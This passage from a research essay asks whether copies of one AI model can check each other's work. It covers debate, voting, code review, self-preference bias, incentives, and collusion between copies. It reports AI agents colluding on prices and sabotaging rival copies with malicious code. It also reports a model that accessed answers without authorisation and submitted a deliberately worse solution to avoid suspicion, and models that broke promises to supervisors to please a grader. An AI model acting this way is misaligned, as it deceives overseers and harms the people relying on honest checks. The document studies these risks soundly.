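Other researchers have studied critics without training them to win. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model solves a programming or logic problem, then the same model, acting as critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution and gives reasons. A weaker model then judges the solution. Because the critic is free to agree, it resembles a sincere dissenter more than an assigned one.

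Elasky and colleagues compared this with a solver who defends the solution unopposed. Their scoring gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. Hearing a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. On the programming problems, adding a second advocate didn't raise the score as much as adding a critic, so the benefit came from the criticism and not just from more computing.

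The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less with a critic than without one. One of these judges did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Both conditions failed together, so the five pairings can't show which matters more.

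The stronger models were better at checking solutions than at solving problems, which is evidence against the idea that copies share all their blind spots. Working alone, these models solved 60–74% of the problems, but they judged 76–91% of solutions correctly. A checker that approved everything would have been right only about as often as the solver. A copy can therefore catch some of another copy's mistakes, because checking an answer is a different and often easier task than finding one.

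Debates between copies may also help human judges. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, such as research on mirror-image forms of life. They recruited judges so that about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading the debate raised the share of correct judgements from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half the sessions, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

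The improvement is real but modest, since guessing would give 50%. The groups had about a hundred people each, so the difference between the two final scores could easily be chance. AI judges gained less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. The small model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges did well before the debate, so the debaters had more room to mislead them than to correct them.

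### Copies and mixed teams that vote

Teams that exchange answers and vote allow a more direct comparison between copies and different models. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 small models whose weights anyone can download. Three agents answered each question, twice read each other's answers and revised their own, then took a majority vote. The agents produce nine answers this way, so a fair comparison is with a vote among nine answers produced separately.

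| Questions | One answer | Three copies debating | Nine separate answers and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debating copies did better than a single copy, but no better than copies that never communicated. They also processed 3.4 times as much text, because each agent had to read the others' answers. The last column shows that one model gives different answers on different attempts, so many of its errors are slips that a vote can remove. Only the errors that remain after a vote may reflect a shared blind spot.

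Even in teams that mixed different models, debate was no more accurate than voting. Eighty teams of three different models averaged 88.4% when they debated and 89.4% when the same models produced nine separate answers and voted. Accuracy depended mainly on the members' ability, ranging from 75.6% for teams of three weak models to 93.7% for teams of three strong ones.

Yet mixing models did seem to help the discussion itself. When the first-round majority was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. Ferreira and colleagues don't adjust this comparison for ability, and differences in ability could account for much of the gap. A strong model outvoted by two weak ones may have a correct solution that persuades them. But when two of three copies are wrong, the question is probably hard for that model, and the third copy may have been right by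 luck.

Mixed teams repaired many wrong majorities but still did no better than voting, partly because discussion also turned some right answers into wrong ones, about half as often as it corrected errors. The separate vote also started with nine answers instead of three, so its majority was wrong less often.

A vote among different models can do much better than a single answer from the best of them. In 19 cases on the knowledge questions, debate among weak and middling models beat the best member's single answer by at least ten points, and voting did better still, with an average gain of 16.4 points. Some of this gain would have come from voting alone, since nine answers from one model also beat a single answer. Comparing the mixed vote with nine votes from the best member would show how much the variety added.

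Ferreira and colleagues also tried to make copies of the same model behave differently. Varying the randomness of their answers had no effect. Giving them characters to play, such as a Roman jurist or a Zen master, lowered accuracy, although it usually fell less in teams with very different characters than in teams with nearly identical ones. At least for small models, giving copies different instructions is a poor substitute for using different models.

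### When exchanging answers does harm

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared three ways of using ten copies of a small model. In one, the copies read each other's reasoning and revised their answers. In another, they read reasoning about unrelated problems. In the third, each copy reviewed its own answer. All three ended in a vote.

| Questions and model | Read each other | Read unrelated reasoning | Reviewed alone |
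|---|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Hard arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Hard arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Academic subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Academic subjects, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Academic subjects, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Copies that read each other's work never did better than copies that reviewed alone, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. They also used two to three times as much text. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the poor results partly to copies adopting the most common answer and partly to extra text disrupting sound reasoning. The study's design may have worsened the results, because the copies saw only shortened versions of each other's reasoning and saw the most confident answers first.

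Discussion can hurt mixed teams too. A different opinion is useful only if the other agents can tell whether it is better than their own. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested teams of three agents, drawn from three older models, with and without discussion. Averaged over three tests, discussion lowered scores by 2.5 points for teams of copies and 2.0 for mixed teams. The mixed teams' results depended heavily on which models were in them. One team of three different models gained 5.6 points on academic questions, while a team with one middling model and two weak ones lost 12.

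Mixed panels look better in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, who had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, and in the mixed panels the opposite was true. But the mixed panels also included some more capable models, and Carro and colleagues gave their members different personal backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from the difference in weights.

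### A hostile member

The case for adding a different model may be strongest when one member of a team is already arguing for a wrong answer. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) built panels of three agents and instructed one to defend a plausible wrong answer. They then replaced one of the honest copies with an honest agent from a different model. The table gives the share of questions that every honest member first answered correctly but at least one later got wrong.

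| Model and questions | Three honest copies | One copy turned hostile | Hostile copy present, one honest copy replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard maths | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The replacement helped in all three settings, and in two of them the panel lost fewer correct answers than three honest copies did. However, ability is again a confounding factor. The replacement model, gpt-oss-120b, raised the honest members' final accuracy on hard maths from 42% to 71% in a Llama panel with no hostile member. It was probably better at maths, so an equally strong copy might have resisted the hostile member too.

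The replacement also changed which questions counted, from those that two honest copies both answered correctly to those that two different models both answered correctly. Correct answers to the second set of questions may well be easier to keep.

Adding a different model to a panel doesn't protect it if that model is the hostile one. When Nilayam and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b the hostile role in a panel with two honest copies of Llama, the copies' final accuracy on hard maths fell to 22%. The researchers still calculate that adding a different model reduces harmful changes of answer on average, unless that model is very likely to be hostile.

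### Reviewing finished work

Companies ask AI to review finished documents or programs more often than to debate questions. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, took 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Claude and models from OpenAI and Google reviewed them in fresh sessions, without the conversations that had produced them.

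One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude found 64, or 42.7%. Claude's best single review found 56 errors, so a second Claude review added 8 and a GPT-5.4 review added 29.

The mixed pair's advantage may come at least partly from having a better second reviewer. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, while neither of Claude's other two sessions found more than 37. On the 29 pieces of work that allow the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. Song therefore doesn't claim to have separated the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a better one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model, was different but weaker, and it did no better than Claude as a sole reviewer.

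There is some evidence that different models notice different errors. Two sessions of Claude shared 52% of the errors that either found, while Claude and the other companies' models shared 37–46%. Claude was better at reviewing programs, and the other models were better at reviewing tutorials. But the models still tended to miss the same errors. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently, they should have found about 96 between them instead of 85. The anti-missile programs that the students wrote separately also failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

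Problems with the records and the scoring weaken the main comparison. Nobody kept the raw output of Claude's reviews. Song excluded one run of another condition because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them. An automatic procedure matched findings to the planted errors, partly by comparing their words with descriptions in Korean. In the run behind the main result, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English while most of the other reviews were in Korean, so the procedure may have undercounted Claude's findings.

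The errors were also artificial, since Claude planted them deliberately, according to Song's logs. A model that can insert an error on request has a concept of that error, so it may not be the kind the model makes without noticing. A test of shared blind spots would have to use a model's unintended mistakes, and a copy might do worse on those than it did here.

### How much copies lose

Several of these experiments treat a team of different models as diverse, but such teams may be less diverse than assumed. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Song reports that Kim and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. A team of the best models from several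 companies may therefore be less varied than it appears.

If different models share most of their errors, a mixed team that does little better than copies of one model is weak evidence against cognitive diversity, because the team has little diversity. The result still matters to a company that can only choose among existing models. The company gives up less by using copies if the available alternatives make mostly the same errors.

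One good experiment supports the claim that using copies instead of mixed models loses little because incentives drive error correction. Kenton and colleagues showed that a critic with the solver's weights, rewarded for winning, kept a weaker judge reliable and improved the solver. The copies that voted had no such reward, so their failures don't count against the claim. But training with the critic closed less than half of the gap to training on true answers. The remaining gap may come from the judge's weakness, the limits on the critic's words, or errors that both the solver and critic missed. Testing a trained critic from a different model of equal ability would help distinguish these causes.

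The experiments with ten copies give a rough idea of how large a blind spot could be. After the last round, none of the ten copies had the right answer on 36% of the hard arithmetic problems for Qwen, 47% for Ministral and 51% for Llama. The copies would probably have solved some of those problems with more attempts or better effort, so these figures are upper limits on the blind spot for small models on difficult problems. But a vote can't select an answer that no copy has produced, and an opponent with the same blind spot can't supply it.

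The loss also depends on the number of copies, because shared blind spots matter more as checkers are added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally able models each have a blind spot covering 10% of errors, and that 6% of errors fall in both blind spots. Each reviewer finds any error outside its own model's blind spot 30% of the time.

| Number of reviewers | Errors that survive copies of one model | Errors that survive an equal mix of both models |
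|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 54% |
| 10 | 13% | 10% |
| 50 | 10% | 6% |

Adding a second model makes almost no difference with two reviewers, but with fifty it removes two fifths of the surviving errors, even though the two models are very similar. If the blind spot were larger, the advantage would show up with fewer reviewers. The experiments described here used between two and ten agents, so they may understate how much even a slightly different model would help a company that runs hundreds of copies.

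## Whether AI copies would have anything to compete for or lose

Kenton and colleagues' critic attacked another copy's solutions because training rewarded it for winning. Most AI checkers work after training has ended, when missing an error usually doesn't change their weights or cause them any loss. A sceptic can therefore accept that incentives correct errors in human institutions and still doubt that a workforce of copies would have such incentives.

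A person who overlooks a fraud may lose a client, a promotion or a licence. An AI copy has no career apart from the other copies and no property to forfeit, and it often stops existing when its current task ends, so it can't be punished later. If a manager dismisses it for careless work, its replacement has the same weights. It also may not care about beating an identical rival. Today's agents lack reputations and courts, and Anthropic notes that they also have no colleagues who remember what they did.

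The usual reply is that an incentive only has to change what a copy does, whether or not the copy minds losing. Opposed rewards in training can do this, and so might penalties while the copies work, lasting records of their reliability, or legal liability for the people who run the copies.

### Penalties, records and liability

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties in simulated markets where two AI firms chose how much of several products to supply. Left alone, the firms often divided the products between them to avoid competing, and half of the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban made no reliable difference. The researchers then published rules with fixed penalties and used a program to monitor the market's results, apply the penalties and keep a permanent log. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. Each arrangement had 90 runs, some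 with two copies of one model and some with models from different companies.

These agents had no money or careers outside the simulation, but they responded to penalties. This is good evidence that copies can have incentives. However, the program could penalise only what showed up in the market's results, and a checker's failure to notice an error may not show up in any results.

A lasting record could help when errors come to light later. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models whether reputation can keep an AI agent honest if its controller can abandon its identity and create another. A good reputation brings the agent more business. In each period it either works honestly for a fee, or steals part of what clients entrust to it and starts again under a new identity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can steal 40% of the business it handles, earns a 5% fee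 for honest work, and pays £1,000 to start again.

| Business the agent handles | Deposit it forfeits for stealing | Immediate gain from stealing instead of working honestly |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | none | −£650 |
| £10,000 | none | £2,500 |
| £10,000 | 30% of the business | −£500 |

An agent with a better reputation can steal more, but it also has more to lose by cheating. If it looks ahead, it will count the future fees it would give up, so it may stay honest even in the second row if rebuilding a reputation takes long enough. A deposit removes the immediate gain from cheating, although tying up the money makes honest work more expensive.

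Developers have begun to build such systems. In 2025 they proposed a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, a public transaction ledger, that includes registries of agents' identities, clients' feedback and evidence about the agents' work. Another standard, from 2026, holds a client's payment until an evaluator accepts the job. But as Gatta and colleagues point out, the identity registry identifies an agent's account, not the person or company behind it.

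Employers use track records to choose between people who differ in skill or honesty. Two AI copies with the same weights, instructions and context are equally reliable, so any difference between their records is luck. An employer can still use their records to learn which instructions work best, or when to replace the whole model. But keeping records will make an individual copy more careful only if its training or instructions have given it a reason to protect its record.

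Making a company liable for the errors its AI copies miss gives it a reason to train critics, buy a second model or hire human reviewers, whatever the copies themselves care about. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists liability as an unsolved problem, because lawyers and governments still have to settle who is liable when no single AI system caused the harm. The people who pay may also know too little to prevent the harm. Dwarkesh Patel expects that in a fully automated firm, the shareholders would know roughly nothing, while the copies in charge would know everything.

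### When a shared goal makes incentives unnecessary

Human institutions need many of their incentives because people's interests conflict with the truth. The auditors in Gujarat reported false readings to keep their clients, and nurses hid mistakes because they feared blame. A copy whose only goal is to get the company's accounts right has neither problem. Finding another copy's error serves that goal, and having no career becomes an advantage because the copy loses nothing by admitting its own errors.

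This argument is stronger for reporting errors than for searching for them. In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser who shares the manager's goals and beliefs has some reason to look for evidence, but one who disagrees has much more. Copies that share a goal and agree about the answer have only the weaker reason to look.

The argument fails if the shared goal is wrong. Suppose a company tells its AI copies to reduce the number of open customer complaints. One copy closes complaints without solving them, and a second copy, which checks the work against the same goal, approves. Adding more checkers with that goal won't help. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that is told to buy shoes and ignores the size and budget that any buyer would take for granted. A checker that takes the instruction just as literally will find nothing wrong.

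It also fails if copies can serve their goal by deceiving an outside judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If a second copy wanted the same high but believable score, it would have good reason to approve the submission, so closer cooperation between such copies would make their reports less reliable to an outsider.

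### Honest groups that still choose wrongly

Copies that share a sound goal may still choose badly as a group. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a hidden-profile task, like the one in which students chose a pilot, and ran 400 episodes per model, each ending in a vote. Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model, chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

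These agents had no careers to protect and gained nothing by hiding facts. Like people in groups, they still failed to mention what only they knew, or gave in once the others seemed to agree. The stronger model did far better without any new incentive, so some failures that seem to come from missing incentives may be due to limited skill and go away as models improve.

In another experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could have noticed contradictions. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to about 62%. Making agents more suspicious would help here but hurt in the hidden-profile task, where the group has to believe a lone member. Anthropic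 argues that human institutions manage both suspicion and trust. Courts, for instance, discount testimony from interested parties but also protect a lone witness.

The agents also made many identical choices. When Anthropic told a group to build something impressive, over half chose either a compiler or a ray tracer, which is a program that draws images by simulating light. They could talk to each other, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a test with limited computing capacity, agents checked the job queue up to 30 times a second to get their own work through. In one run they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different histories and come from different companies.

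Copies did better at finding errors in software. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. Another agent decided which findings were new and valid. The group running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents that searched separately found 21 using about a quarter as much computing. The agents searching separately had been told to look in the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per unit of computing.

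Nobody rewarded the agents in the group for competing, but they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. They also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found. All the agents ran on the same model, so it could detect those 9 flaws, and different working arrangements were enough to reveal them.

Groups that built a computer game together worked less well. Agents on older models made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned many of those changes. Agents on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflict mainly by keeping to their own files, so they rarely corrected each other's work. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed most of their changes. Assigning roles or putting one agent in charge made little difference.

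### Copies that fix prices

If copies have something to gain, they may cooperate to get it. Anthropic put three to eight agents with identical costs in a market and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

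In the simulated market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), each of four sellers earns 0.08 per round at the competitive price and 0.20 if they all charge the monopoly price. If one seller then undercuts the others, it can earn 0.34 while their profits fall to 0.08. But the others can respond by cutting their own prices, so a seller that looks ahead may prefer to keep prices high.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one condition at a time, mostly in markets where the sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1. They made sellers patient or impatient by telling them how far ahead to maximise profit.

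| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient copies | 22% |
| Two impatient copies | about 0% |
| One patient and one impatient copy | 10% |
| Two copies, one with less market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient copies | 36% |
| Four patient copies | 11% |
| Five patient copies | 3% |

The first two rows show that identical copies can collude or compete depending on a few words in their instructions. Differences in goals and information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size didn't.

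Mixing models from different companies did not reliably reduce collusion either. Lee measured how much of the extra profit available from perfect collusion the sellers captured. Markets of four Claude copies captured 79%, Gemini copies 72% and DeepSeek copies 24%. GPT copies captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Only markets with one seller from each company were significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently.

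The researcher Eric Drexler argues that people too readily assume powerful AI systems would collude against their supervisors. He thinks collusion is harder when there are many systems with different knowledge and goals, when a single defector can expose the rest, and when the systems can hardly communicate and make one-off decisions instead of meeting repeatedly. Designers can choose these conditions, for example by having some systems propose answers and others criticise them. Critics reply that twenty systems much cleverer than their supervisors would probably find a way to cooperate if they would all gain from it.

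Copies are the difficult case for Drexler because, as one critic objected, they might have no reason to betray each other. Drexler accepted that copies will give the same answer to the same question, deceptive or not, and that they might support each other's deceptions even when asked different questions. He therefore recommends treating several copies as a single source of information for some purposes. He still thinks some precautions would work on copies, such as limiting their communication, denying them a shared clock, and rerunning a copy from a saved state to see how it behaves in different circumstances.

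The pricing experiments partly support him. Collusion became much weaker with five sellers, and it depended on repeated rounds. The experiments also show that closing private channels isn't enough to prevent collusion if copies can coordinate through public information. But price-fixing is an unusually favourable setting for collusion, because all the sellers can gain at the buyers' expense. When a critic and a solver divide a fixed reward, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, one can gain only at the other's expense, so they would have a reason to collude only if they cared about something besides that reward.

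### Copies that fight each other

Anthropic also found conflict between agents that would have done better by cooperating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does best in any single round by betraying the other, but all the players do better over time if they cooperate. The agents could communicate, yet they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

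The conflict was more serious when Anthropic had three copies of a model each rewrite the same program in a different language. Nobody had told them about each other, and they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. In most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one copy locked out the others or the copies never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had won by force. In many truces, the copies apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

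This is strong evidence that identical weights don't guarantee cooperation. In both this experiment and the pricing one, the copies pursued whatever goals they were given, so a company can make them compete just by changing their instructions. It is harder to make them compete at finding errors. The copies attacked each other because that was a quick way to win and nobody was judging their programs.

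In several episodes, Mythos 5 copies agreed to judge their three versions by performance tests, and the losers gave up their own instructions and accepted the winner. But the copy programming in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral and still favour Rust. Even a contest the copies had invented themselves gave them a reason to manipulate how it was judged.

### Whether models go easy on their own work

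Human checkers are often lenient towards themselves because they have a reputation to protect, but copies might be lenient for other reasons. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve models to judge whether programs passed particular tests. GPT-5 judged 97% of all tests correctly, but it was about 20 times as likely to miss a failed test in its own programs as in those written by unrelated models. For nine of the other eleven models, the ratio was below 2. On a separate test of following instructions, a majority vote among five models reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

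These figures may reflect a blind spot in GPT-5 rather than leniency towards itself. A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes a program may misunderstand it in the same way when it judges one, and no reward for honesty would correct that misunderstanding.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical of earlier evidence that LLM judges favour their own answers. They tested whether judges chose their own wrong answers over correct ones more often than they chose another model's wrong answers to the same questions. On average, the ordinary difficulty of judging the answers explained about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. On a reading test, one small model chose its own wrong answers 30% of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers even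 more often. Most of the models were small or old, so the study doesn't rule out the bias that Pombal and colleagues found in GPT-5.

A copy's leniency also depends on whether it judges the work in the conversation that produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate code they had just written, either in the same conversation or in a new one. Models rated a working piece of code above a faulty one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when they rated the code in the same response that produced it. In one case, Claude Opus 4 leaked a confidential document and rated the risk of the leak as 0 out of 10 in that conversation, but as 9 or 10 in a new one.

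Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias therefore seems to come from having the earlier work in the same conversation, not from identical weights. Lerner and Tetlock found something similar in people, who defend a judgement once they have committed to it. A company can avoid most of the problem by giving the work to a fresh copy of the model, but human institutions can't make a fresh copy of an auditor who approved last year's accounts.

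A fresh copy can be a useful reviewer, but this varies by model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5, each reviewed both models' programs.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 |
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 |

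Codex corrected errors in programs written by its own model almost as well as Claude did. Claude changed little in programs written by its own model, but Codex fixed no more of them and broke several that worked. Claude was better at writing programs, so these results probably depend more on ability than on loyalty.

Many reviewers are lenient towards everyone. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed correct and incorrect programs written by all ten. Seven accepted 77–95% of the incorrect programs, and the other three rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. None was reliable enough to serve as a check with the information it had. Replacing a copy with a different model would not have solved this, and neither would rewarding strictness alone, because the strict reviewers rejected so many correct programs.

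### Rewards that aim at the grader

A reward for accuracy would be better, but training can reward only what the grader recognises as accurate. Højmark and colleagues tested whether models learn to do what their developers want or what the models think the grader rewards. The two usually coincide, so we usually can't tell from a model's ordinary behaviour which it has learned.

Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

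| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify official reports. When the researchers tested coding style instead of honesty, the trend was clear on some tasks and weak on others. Released models also go through safety training, which might change the result.

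The experiment answers part of the sceptic's argument. A copy may have no career, but training can make it care about a grader's approval. If it expects the grader to reward honesty, it mostly keeps its promises. But approval depends on what the grader can see, so a checker trained this way has a reason to find errors only if the grader will recognise them. If it expects the grader to prefer a clean report, it may leave out errors it has already found. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model's behaviour is least predictable when the grader is flawed or absent.

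The Gujarat reform dealt with a similar problem by repeating a random fifth of the auditors' readings. A company could do the same with its copies' work, but the checks would discipline the copies only if they couldn't tell which work would be checked. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a test and adjust their answers accordingly. Random checks also need someone who can establish the truth independently, as the engineering colleges did by taking their own measurements. This becomes harder when the copies are more capable than the people supervising them.
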